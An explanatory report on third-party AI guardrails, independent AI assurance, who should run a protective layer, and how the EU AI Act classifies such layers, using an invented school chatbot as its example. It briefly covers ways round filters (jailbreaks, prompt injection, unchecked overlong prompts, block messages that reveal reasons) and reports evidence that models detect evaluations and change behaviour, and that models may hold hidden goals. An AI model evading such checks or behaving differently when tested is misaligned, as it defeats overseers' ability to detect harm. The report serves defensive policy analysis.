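# Third-party protective layers for AI and independent AI safety assurance: what regulators and standards bodies require

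## What protective layers and independent assurance are

A protective layer for AI is software that sits between an AI system and its users, inspects what passes between them, and can block, change or report it. Vendors sell such software as "guardrails", "content filters" or "AI gateways". The developer of a model (the organisation that builds it) often has its own filters, but this report is concerned with layers run by third parties. Independent assurance providers check an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and tell others what they found. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term "assurance" to accountancy and describes the work as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Regulators have written much more about assurance than about protective layers, and buyers can easily assume that one does the job of the other.

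Suppose a school group gives its 10,000 pupils a chatbot that runs on a commercial developer's language model. The school group is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use. The pupils send 100,000 messages a day, of which 50 are harmful, such as requests for help in hurting a classmate. The group buys a filter from a separate company to screen messages before they reach the chatbot. The filter misses 10% of the harmful messages (its miss rate) and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Each day, it lets through about five harmful messages and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. The school group, the filter and all the numbers are invented.

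### One message through the layer

When a pupil submits a question, the text goes first to the filter company's server, a proxy that receives, inspects and forwards the traffic. Cloudflare's *Guardrails* describes a commercial product of this kind, a gateway between an application and model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. The deployer chooses which categories to check for, such as violence, hate or sexual content, and the same checks apply whichever model is behind the gateway. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a set-up in which the gateway runs each prompt through Llama Guard, a separate safety model.

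If the check finds nothing, the message goes on to the chatbot. If it finds something, the deployer's settings determine what happens next. A flagged message still reaches the model, but the gateway logs it for someone to review. A blocked message never reaches the model. MLflow, a software platform for machine-learning projects, also lets its gateway "sanitize" a message by masking the offending part and sending on the rest. If a pupil pasted in a friend's email address while asking for help with a party invitation, the pupil would still get the invitation, but the model would never receive the address. When MLflow's gateway blocks a message, the sender gets an error with the name of the guardrail and the reason. A school might hesitate to show pupils the reason, since it can help them get round the filter as well as reword honest questions.

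The model's answer passes back through the gateway for a second check, because an innocent-looking question can draw a harmful reply. Cloudflare's gateway can flag the reply or withhold it before the pupil reads it. These checks run outside the model, which has its own safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes combining safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors as increasingly common, and adds that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

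An AI agent needs more checkpoints because it also acts, by calling tools, which are programs that search files, send email or run code. If the school's chatbot can send email for pupils, an email could do damage even when the wording of the conversation is harmless throughout. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four points at which a guardrail can inspect an agent's work: the user's input, the tool call the agent proposes, the content the tool returns, and the final output. Inspecting the returned content matters because a web page or document can carry a prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not intend.

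Only some of the four possible checkpoints may be switched on, so a buyer has to ask the vendor which ones are. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent's guardrail checks for violence on input and output but not on tool calls. The gateway then doesn't scan tool calls for violence, even if the model's own guardrail is set to do so.

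Microsoft has also published the Agent Control Specification, an open specification that divides an agent's run more finely. It has eight checkpoints: start-up, user input, before and after each call to the model, before and after each tool call, final output, and shutdown. At each one a policy returns a verdict of allow, warn, deny or escalate, and it can also redact. Microsoft's worked example is an email agent that must not write to outsiders:

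1. The agent asks to run the tool that sends email.
2. Before the tool runs, the host program (the software in which the agent operates) hands over the tool's name and the details of the call, including the recipient's address.
3. A written rule compares the address with the permitted ones and, for an outside recipient, returns "deny".
4. The host program does not run the tool, and no email leaves.

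The rule checks only the address, so the wording of the request doesn't affect it. Other cases need more context. Microsoft points out that a credential that is safe for posting a meeting summary becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A checker that receives only the text of one message can't account for this, so the specification lets the host program pass along the session history. It also provides for "fail-closed" handling, which in engineering usually means that nothing goes ahead if the check fails to run. A school that wants the same for its chatbot has to accept that an outage at the filter company will stop the chatbot too.

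### Three kinds of checker

The oldest way for the software to decide whether a message is harmful is to apply a fixed rule, either a list of words or a pattern for a string of characters. agentgateway, another gateway product, uses such patterns to find card numbers, US social security numbers and email addresses. The check is fast and gives the same result every time. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), finds that fixed rules need little computing power and are easy to interpret, but are weak against new attacks that match no existing pattern. They also handle ordinary language poorly. A rule against the word "kill" would block an essay question on *To Kill a Mockingbird* but miss a threat in which the word is misspelt.

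A trained classifier is a model, usually a small one, that has learned from examples to sort text into categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains the usual procedure. People write a policy, collect thousands of texts and label each as safe or unsafe under that policy. The classifier trains on the labelled texts but never receives the policy, so it must infer the dividing line from what the unsafe examples have in common. It runs quickly and takes little compute, and *SoK* finds that trained classifiers handle unfamiliar attacks better than fixed rules do. However, changing the policy requires new examples and new training. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem with the early moderation classifiers of OpenAI and Google, and notes that they were not designed for long conversations. If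 the school group decides in November that the chatbot must also refuse to write graded coursework, a classifier trained on violence and hate will have no category for those requests.

The third kind of checker is a second language model that receives a written policy together with the message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and returns both a conclusion and its reasoning. The school could write its coursework rule in a paragraph, test it on old messages and revise it the next day. OpenAI recommends this method when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or when examples are scarce.

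It also acknowledges two weaknesses. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still judge content more accurately, and the reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the admissions of weakness are probably the most reliable of them.

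A buyer cannot tell which kind they are getting from the label "LLM-based" on a vendor's data sheet. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model* notes that many guardrails built on language models have learned a fixed set of categories and need retraining or relabelling for a new one. It would help the school to ask whether it can change the policy itself and how long a change takes to work.

Operators combine these methods. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers, tuned to miss little even if that means more false alarms, and then has a reasoning model review only what they flag. Sometimes this review runs in the background while the user already has a reply, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if it finds a problem. Similarly, a filter for 100,000 school messages a day might apply patterns and a classifier to every message and use a language model only for the uncertain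 cases.

A checker covers only the harms its makers had in mind, whatever method it uses. *Introducing any-guardrail*, a post from the software company Mozilla.ai, reports that a single guardrail model usually addresses only some harms. It adds that one of the most common complaints is poor performance in a company's own setting, either because the categories do not fit or because real messages differ from the training text. Twelve-year-olds' slang, for example, could easily differ from that text.

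### What assessors do and what they hand over

The filter company tells the school group that its product misses 10% of harmful messages. That claim needs checking, and standards bodies classify the check by who does it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards organisations share, distinguishes three kinds. When the filter company tests its own filter, or hires a consultant who works under its control to do so, the activity is first-party. When the school group tests the filter before buying, or pays someone to do so on its behalf, the activity is second-party, because the school group has a user's interest in the result. A third-party assessor is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the result.

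AI policy mostly uses "third party" more loosely, to mean any body that neither developed the AI system nor is controlled by its developer, and this report uses that sense from here on. The filter company is then a third party to the chatbot but still the first party to its own filter, so calling the filter "third-party" doesn't mean that anyone independent has tested it.

The main forms of assurance differ in who does the work, who relies on it and what exists at the end.

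| Form | Who does it | For whom | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Developer, deployer or outside laboratory | Whoever decides on release or purchase | Measurements, such as a miss rate |
| Audit | An auditor; for independent assurance, one from outside | Boards, customers, regulators | A signed report on whether stated criteria are met |
| Certification | A certifier independent of the supplier | Buyers and regulators | A written statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard |
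| Accreditation | An accreditation body | Everyone who relies on certificates or test reports | Official recognition that a certifier or laboratory is competent and impartial |
| Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act | The maker, or a "notified body" (an assessor with official designation under EU law) | Authorities and buyers | Proof of whether the system meets the Act's requirements |

An evaluation can be as simple as sending a thousand harmful test messages to the filter and counting how many get through. The count becomes a pass or a fail only if someone has set a threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. It uses "verification" only for confirming that a specific claim is true. Under these definitions,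 using an evaluation to check the filter company's 10% figure would be verification.

An audit starts from requirements that already exist, as the ISO/IEC definition specifies. The auditor of the filter company might read incident records, interview staff and check whether anyone reviews the flagged messages. Sending the filter a thousand test messages would not provide this information. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports on AI developers to follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Boards and executives would get the full report, as would regulators in some cases. Outsiders, such as a school relying on an audit of its chatbot's developer, might get a summary or a redacted version.

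Certification, by definition, requires a third party. ISO/IEC call a supplier's own statement that its product conforms a "declaration", even if the supplier markets the product as "certified". A certificate covers only a stated scope, and the certifier can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC also note that a certificate does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

Accreditation applies to organisations that check products, such as a laboratory that tests filters, and not to the products themselves. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as confirming that an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently. The UK's national accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

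"Conformity assessment" is the most confusing term because it has a broad and a narrow meaning. ISO/IEC defines it as any demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, which includes testing, certification and even accreditation. The EU AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, limit it to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. They also describe the CE marking as a mark that the provider (the Act's word for the developer) uses to indicate that its system conforms. The mark is therefore the provider's own statement, and buyers have to ask whether an outside body took part in the assessment.

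### Judging an organisation and stopping a message

An assessor reaches a judgement, usually at intervals, and so cannot hold back an alarming message when a pupil writes it. The filter can do this because it acts on all 100,000 messages a day. But it cannot detect how the developer trains its models, who can copy them, or what the managers do with a report of harm. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", wrong conclusions that come from treating one part as if it were enough to assess the whole. For example, a good score for a filter can lead people to a wrong conclusion about the company whose model it guards.

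Protective layers and independent assurance also differ in timing. AI systems change constantly, and Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Product standards partly address this through what ISO/IEC call surveillance, which means systematically repeating checks to keep a certificate valid. Brundage and colleagues would go further by automatically monitoring the parts that change fastest and letting findings expire once their assumptions no longer hold. This would make an auditor's knowledge more current, but the auditor would still only report findings.

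Protective layers and independent assurance can supply each other with evidence. Cloudflare's gateway logs prompts, responses and the guardrails it enforced, and an auditor could use those logs to see what the filter did in a given week. The filter in turn needs someone to test it. Suppose the filter company updates its classifier and the miss rate rises from 10% to 20%. The filter still processes every message and the school still has last spring's certificate, but ten harmful messages a day now get through instead of five. The school will find out only if someone tests the filter again.

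## Deciding who should run the protective layer

The school group hired a filter company, but others could run the protective layer. The developer of the language model can screen messages on its own servers. Pupils or parents could choose and install their own software. A public or non-profit body could run a layer, or license the companies that run one.

| Who runs the layer | What the operator can see | What it can stop | Who pays | To whom it owes loyalty |
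|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Text, account history, tool calls that pass through its servers, the model's internals | Replies, tool calls and whole accounts; it can also retrain or withdraw the model | The developer, out of its sales | Its owners |
| A filter company hired by the deployer | Prompts and replies; tool calls and user records if the deployer connects them | Messages and tool calls at that deployer | The deployer | The deployer |
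| A provider the user chooses | Whatever the user shares and the AI company lets out | What reaches that user | The user, advertisers or donors | The user, at least in theory |
| A public or non-profit body, or its licensees | Whatever a contract or the law opens to it | Anything that developers or deployers route through it | Taxpayers, donors or licensees' customers | The public or its mission, and in practice its funders |

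The developer can observe the model far better than anyone else, and normally only it can inspect the internals (the numerical activity inside the model while it composes a reply). But it may know little about the users. If all 10,000 pupils reach the model through one school account, the developer receives 100,000 messages a day from a single customer. It can't tell that the same twelve-year-old has asked about knives four evenings in a row unless the school sends an identifier for each pupil. The developer also earns money when people use the model, and a filter that refuses too much drives customers away. Scandals do too, so the developer has a real interest in safety, but mostly in preventing the harms that customers and journalists notice.

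A deployer knows things about its users that no developer does. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) shows how to use that knowledge by building fixed rules into the tools that an AI agent calls. In its flight-booking test, the ordinary tool for cancelling a ticket requires only the ticket's number. The guarded version also requires the customer's identity and checks that this customer owns the ticket. A gateway that inspects only the conversation has no record of who owns each ticket. A school could similarly use its timetable to let the chatbot email only the pupil's own teachers. The school would need programmers to do this, though; the researchers added such parameters to 6 of the 16 tools in the booking test and to 6 of the 8 in a medical one.

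A company that supplies a school's filter answers to the school, which wants few complaints from parents about harm or from teachers about blocked homework. Pupils pay nothing and have no say in the settings.

### Middleware, or letting users choose

The best-developed proposal for giving users a say comes from the politics of social media. In 2020 a Stanford University working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware" in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, a study of the power of the largest online platforms. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) quotes the group's definition of middleware as "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". Users would choose among competing providers. One user might take a news feed from a newspaper,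 and another might choose a G-rated Facebook from Disney, an example Keller (2021) gives in *The Future of Platform Power*.

*The Future of Platform Power* (Fukuyama, 2021) is mainly concerned with the power of a few companies to amplify some political voices and silence others, not with protecting users from toxic content. Fukuyama argues that public policy cannot aim to eliminate such content, because freedom of speech covers most of it. Writing a year before Elon Musk bought Twitter, he said that people who trusted its management with that power should consider how they would feel if a media tycoon like Rupert Murdoch controlled the company.

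A chatbot filter that users choose for themselves can spare them replies they don't want, but it does little for the people they might harm. A pupil who wants help hurting a classmate is unlikely to install a filter that blocks it. Hogg and colleagues find the same limit on social media, where hiding an abusive post from its target does little good while everyone else can still read it.

Keller, a Stanford specialist in platform regulation who supports middleware, lists four unsolved problems: processing the platforms' huge volume of data, paying the providers, covering the cost of judging content, and protecting the privacy of users' friends. To illustrate the financial problems, she cites the Internet Content Rating Association, which planned in the early 2000s to let people filter the web with lists from curators they trusted, such as a church or Planned Parenthood. The curators never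 appeared. The work was hard and thankless, and the scheme gave them no way to earn money from it.

Fukuyama responded to the privacy concern by saying that providers would not see what a user's friends share privately. Keller agrees that this protects the friends, but points out that a provider might then miss content from over 80% of Facebook users.

Fukuyama, the best-known advocate of user-chosen layers, accepted most of this. By July 2021 he thought that only a lighter version was politically feasible, in which middleware adds labels or credibility ratings to what the platform serves. Platforms would still do the basic safety filtering themselves, removing pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement, because that work is complex and costly. They would also have to share advertising revenue with the middleware providers, which he expected to require regulation.

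Hogg and colleagues suggest that much of the discussion may soon apply to AI agents too. Some of the obstacles are smaller for agents. A small start-up can't rank the roughly 500 million posts that appear on X each day, but a chatbot filter has to process only one person's conversation. Friends' data is also less of a problem, though a pupil can still paste in a classmate's messages. Access remains the hard part. Block Party, a popular anti-harassment tool, had to shut down after it lost access to X's API, the interface through which outside software reaches the platform. A chatbot company could close its own interface just as easily.

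### Scientist AI as a guardrail

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio worries that a guardrail built from one of today's AI models might have hidden goals. These models learn by imitating people and then by earning approval, which he thinks can give them goals that nobody intended. His Montreal non-profit, LawZero, wants to build "Scientist AI", a system that predicts what will happen but doesn't try to bring anything about. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as an external control layer that withholds approval from another system's risky actions.

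Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in three stages:

1. Software prepares the training text so that "someone claimed X" stays separate from "X is true". Most ordinary text enters as a record of what somebody claimed.
2. A predictor learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all that evidence. Training never rewards it for what happens after people act on its answers.
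3. Ordinary program code, which people can audit, asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if an action goes ahead, compared with doing nothing. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the code withholds the action.

The comparison uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of harm. Suppose the predictor estimates the chance of harm at 1 in 1,000 if the school's chatbot doesn't send an email and 1 in 100 if it does. The odds rise about tenfold, from 1:999 to 1:99, so the log-odds rise by about 2.3. If the threshold is 2, the code holds back the email. The guardrail compares each action with doing nothing, so it does not block every action in a situation that was already risky.

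Bengio and colleagues then consider the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would let serious harm through its own guardrail. They prove, under stated assumptions, that this probability is at most C × R. To define R, the possible starting predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply the share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

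Those figures are invented, and the conclusion holds only if the real ones are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong safety judgements that all fit together, which a predictor would rarely produce by accident. They expect C to be modest because nothing in the training favours harmful outcomes. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on measurement. The data-preparation stage also has no completed algorithm yet, only a list of requirements.

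The proof addresses only whether the predictor itself would develop hidden goals. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse by humans, honest mistakes, prompt injection or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. A school's 50 harmful messages a day are misuse, so the school can learn almost nothing from the proof about how many of them such a guardrail would catch. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also leaves open whether the guardrail would hold against an agent that hides its goals.

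In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that AI without hidden goals is possible. LawZero's July announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), more carefully calls the work a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them but reports no results. LawZero has run experiments on existing language models, including one in which the models detected disturbances to their own internal activity, but that experiment did not test a guardrail. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero has about 40 staff and has not decided what its eventual product will be. Its immediate goal is a tool that attaches to other companies' models, but a school can't plan around it yet.

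### Objections to an outside layer, and the replies

The main argument for an outside layer is that its operator has no stake in the developer's sales. The school's filter company earns nothing extra when a pupil chats for another hour. But it has other interests, such as getting its contract renewed, and a non-profit has funders. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that LawZero started with about $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. LawZero is now seeking money from the Canadian government. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, whose largest customers include the companies that a LawZero guardrail would restrain. Nothing suggests that the gift came with conditions, but a public body that licensed such a layer would still want to know about it.

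An outside layer can also apply one policy to several models. With a gateway like Cloudflare's, the school could change developers and keep its rules. However, one bad update to the gateway would weaken the protection of every chatbot behind it at once. If the developer's own filters stay on, they provide a second barrier, although they may miss some of the same messages as the gateway.

A filter company is easier to replace than a developer if there are other filter companies to choose from. Madhavi Singh, whose research appears on the competition-policy site ProMarket, argues that a few companies could come to control middleware. Her remedies include compulsory API access and structural separation, which usually means barring a company from owning businesses at both levels. A single school group can't impose either remedy, but it can keep its policy and test messages in a form that another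 vendor could use.

Outsiders have less access than the developer, and giving them more means letting them read more private messages. To avoid this on social media, Hogg and colleagues discuss running the provider's software on the platform's servers, so that the provider never sees any user's data. They concede that this asks a lot of the platforms, which would probably refuse unless they were paid or legally required to do it. A school could do something simpler and run the filter on its own machines, if its vendor allows it. The school would still have data-protection duties, and the filter would still have no access to the model's internals.

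Checking also takes time. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a commercial guardrail that keeps response times down by rejecting prompts over its length limit without checking them. It reports that few prompts exceed the limit and most are under 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words). In a school, this could easily affect a pupil who pastes in a whole essay for comment. The school should ask whether its own product blocks overlong prompts or passes them on unchecked. Blocking them is a nuisance, but passing them on would give pupils a simple way round the filter.

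Another objection is that the filter is usually smaller and weaker than the model it checks. According to Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'*, LawZero's ultimate goal is guardrails at least as capable as the frontier models they monitor. That would answer the objection, but running two models of that size on every message could nearly double the computing bill. Some checks do not need a capable model, such as the rule that compares a customer with the owner of a ticket, which gives the same result however capable the agent is. The objection is strongest when the harm lies in the meaning of a long technical answer, which a small model may fail to interpret correctly.

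The hardest objection is that every arrangement gives somebody power over speech. Fukuyama, quoted by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argues that big private corporations have neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to decide which information to amplify or suppress. A filter company that serves thousands of schools would face the same complaint. Handing the layer to the state creates a different problem, at least in the United States. Keller explains that the First Amendment stops lawmakers there from forcing platforms to take down many kinds of dangerous speech.

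Middleware advocates reply that users should choose for themselves. Hogg and colleagues acknowledge that this creates problems too, including tools that permit abuse and shared blocklists with vague criteria. One compromise they describe combines a tightly controlled layer for sensitive functions, possibly with formal certification, and a more open layer above it where users choose. A school could apply the same principle by setting the same rules on threats and self-harm for everyone and letting parents decide about things like violent fiction.

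On balance, the school group is better off buying a filter that it can replace and leaving the developer's own filters on behind it. The school has a legitimate say over what its chatbot discusses with children, and it holds the records needed to write the best rules. Software that users choose for themselves would leave out the pupils who most need watching. A layer run by a public body might suit dangers that no single school can judge, such as help with biological weapons, but that body would need access that developers have little reason to offer unasked.

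### Layers and audits on three failures

For some failures, who runs the layer matters less than whether to use a layer or an audit. The table compares layers and audits on three cases: a chatbot that gives one pupil a harmful answer, a model with a dangerous capability that its developer has not disclosed, and a developer that ignores its own safety plan.

| | One harmful answer | Undisclosed dangerous capability | Ignored safety plan |
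|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own layer | Can stop it | Can restrict its use, if the developer wants to | No independent check |
| Filter the deployer buys | Can stop it | May block some requests that draw on it | Cannot detect it |
| Software the user chooses | Can hide it from a willing user | May hide some of the results from that user | Cannot detect it |
| Public or non-profit layer | Can stop it, if the traffic passes through | Could detect it, if the body may also test the model | Cannot detect it from messages alone |
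| Independent audit | Can find a pattern afterwards | Can detect it with the right tests and access; cannot block it | Can detect it from records and interviews; cannot block it |

People build protective layers to stop harmful answers. Either the developer's filter or the school's can block such an answer, but an auditor can only count the ones that got through afterwards.

Suppose the model can break into computer networks and its developer has not disclosed this. If no pupil asks for help with hacking, a filter has nothing to detect. If a pupil does ask, and the school has switched on only the categories for violence, hate and sexual content, the request goes through. A hacking category might stop the request and so protect this school, but it would not make the developer's other customers any safer.

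Finding the capability takes tests designed to draw it out, ideally run on the model without its filters. An auditor can run them if the developer grants access. Even then, the results may mislead, because Bengio and colleagues point to evidence that models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that Scientist AI could also help by generating stress tests while another system is still in training. It would need the developer's cooperation, just as a human evaluator does.

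A developer can ignore its safety plan without leaving any trace in its chatbot's messages. If a developer promises to hold back each new model until outside testers have finished, and then releases one early, the chatbot still answers pupils as politely as before and the school's filter detects nothing unusual. The developer's own protective layer doesn't help, because it is run by the same organisation that broke the promise. An auditor could find the breach by comparing the testers' records with the release date.

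The choice of who should run the protective layer depends on who has the authority to inspect the system and is willing to report what they find. Langenbucher, a law professor, warns in *AI Gatekeepers* that new AI compliance firms have little reputation to lose, which gives them a reason to issue overly positive certificates. Langenbucher also describes an "expectation gap", in which the public assumes that a certificate covers far more than the narrow question the assessor answered. For instance, a certificate for a model's data security would not be evidence that the developer had kept its promise about testing.

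Even an honest auditor who finds the breach can't recall the model. The developer's board can, a regulator may be able to, and customers can leave. If the school receives a summary of the audit, its gateway lets it move pupils to another developer's model while keeping the same filter and rules.

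## Working out which laws apply to the layer

Suppose the school group is in the European Union. The EU AI Act sets duties according to how risky an AI system is. Data-protection law applies because the filter reads what children write, and product-liability law helps settle who pays if the filter fails and someone is hurt. If the chatbot only helps with homework, the AI Act requires little of the filter, and the school group should spend most of its effort on data protection and liability. If the chatbot also grades pupils, the AI Act becomes the hardest of the three to comply with.

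The Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two groups: AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I), and sensitive uses, including education, employment and credit scoring (Annex III). The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

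The most detailed official guide to what counts as high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also do not appear to be final. A help-desk page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still describes them as a draft, though its wording dates from before the consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The draft also predates the Omnibus, which changed a definition the draft quotes, so anyone classifying a filter has to read the two together.

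### Whether the layer is an AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission points out that some software, including some automated decision-making systems, does not meet this definition. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote.

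A filter that only checks a word list or matches the pattern of card numbers is ordinary software, because it infers nothing. A trained classifier and a language model that compares a message with the school's written policy are both AI systems, because they infer. A filter that runs patterns first and a classifier afterwards is also an AI system. The company that makes an AI filter is a provider in its own right, and the school is then the deployer of two AI systems, the chatbot and the filter.

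A vendor that sells only patterns does not have to classify its own product. It can still have duties under Article 25, which covers any tools or components that go into somebody else's high-risk system.

### Safety components

A filter exists to keep people safe, so it may well be a "safety component" under the Act, but that alone does not make it high-risk.

Under Article 3(14), a component of a product or of an AI system can qualify as a safety component either because it fulfils a safety function or because of the consequences of its failure. The Omnibus added that a component has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property (the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, reproduces the text from the Official Journal). The European Commission looks for this intention in the instructions, the technical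 documentation and the sales material. One of its examples of a safety component is a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes too close. A vendor that advertises its filter as protection against self-harm has probably given it a safety function too.

A component can also qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its maker intended. The Commission's example is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. The system is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or a fire. An AI system that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would leave a room cold or raise the bill.

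Under this test, the Commission counts wrong outputs as failures, including false negatives and false positives, so a filter would fail if it missed a threat or wrongly blocked a message. Harm to health includes psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to perform ordinary tasks. Reputational damage, purely financial loss and inconvenience do not count. The danger must also be more than a theoretical possibility.

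The Commission describes endangerment as an increase in hazard, but it also includes cases in which an AI system causes a product to remain in an unsafe state or prevents a protective response. The first part of this description would support a filter company's argument that its product cannot endanger anyone, because a missed message leaves the user no worse off than having no filter. But a toy maker that puts a chatbot in a doll only because a filter screens the replies would find that argument hard to sustain, since the doll's safety would depend on the filter.

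The Omnibus narrows the purpose test. According to recital 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the same recital, an AI system does not acquire a safety function merely by operating inside a regulated product. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, but Article 6(1b) still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

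If the doll's filter only keeps conversation on dinosaurs, Article 6(1a) would exclude it. If the toy maker also relies on that filter to stop the doll from suggesting that a child swallow a battery, Article 6(1b) would include it again. Renaming a protective filter a "quality tool" is therefore unlikely to help a vendor if people depend on it for safety.

### When a safety component is high-risk

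Under Annex I, a safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that the listed EU laws cover and that must undergo third-party conformity assessment. The list includes laws on toys, machinery, lifts, medical devices and vehicles. Some of these laws let a manufacturer do the assessment itself if it follows harmonised standards (official technical standards that support EU law). The European Commission argues that this option does not change the classification, so a toy maker could not avoid the high-risk classification by assessing its own doll. The Omnibus does exclude products that need third-party assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

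A filter on a website that helps pupils with homework does not become high-risk through Annex I, which lists laws on products such as toys and lifts.

Annex III covers safety components only in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of electricity or water. The European Commission interprets the term more strictly there, requiring the component to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly. Components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm and systems used solely for cybersecurity do not count. A member state must also have designated the operator as critical under a separate directive.

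If an electricity company lets an AI agent propose commands for its network, a layer that only detects prompt injection would probably not be a safety component, because it looks like a cybersecurity tool. A layer that blocks any command likely to overload a transformer would probably be a safety component, because it prevents physical damage. The Commission also considers whether a separate backup could prevent the same damage. If an independent circuit breaker would cut the power anyway, the company has a better argument that the layer is not a safety component.

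### Layers inside a larger high-risk system

A filter that is not a safety component can still become high-risk as part of a larger system. The European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Otherwise a company could split a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts and claim that none of them was high-risk. The same principle applies to AI agents that work together through linked actions.

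For example, an employer might use one model to discard "inappropriate" job applications and another to rank the rest. Recruitment is a high-risk use, and the first model determines which applications are ranked. The two would count as one high-risk system even if different companies supplied them.

The Commission excludes components that are genuinely separable, go into service independently and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields describes this exception as limited. If the employer also had a chatbot that answered questions about office opening hours, a filter against abusive messages to that chatbot would probably qualify, because it would have no effect on who gets the job.

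The Act also has an exemption for systems that fall within an Annex III use but perform only minor tasks, such as sorting files before a person reads them. The Commission calls this the "filter mechanism", but it is unrelated to content filters. Systems that profile people do not qualify, and a layer that builds up a risk score for each user over weeks is likely to be profiling them. Adding a human reviewer does not make a system exempt either.

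Parts of the Act already apply to systems that are not high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains that since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to ensure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The ban can apply to a general image generator that lacks adequate safeguards. The Omnibus's recitals give prompt guardrails and content filtering as examples of such safeguards. This is one of the few places where EU law on AI directly describes a protective layer.

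### Written agreements, and customers who become providers

Most of the duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, so a buyer has to know whether it could become one. The European Commission lists the circumstances in Article 25(1):

- A company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
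- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk.

An employer that buys a general chatbot and sets it to rank job applicants could become a provider by changing the chatbot's purpose, even without writing any code. This depends largely on how the developer presented the chatbot. If the developer promotes it for every kind of task and does not clearly exclude high-risk ones, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. The chatbot would then have been high-risk from the start, and its developer would have the provider's duties. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not prevent this if the advertisements show the chatbot sorting CVs.

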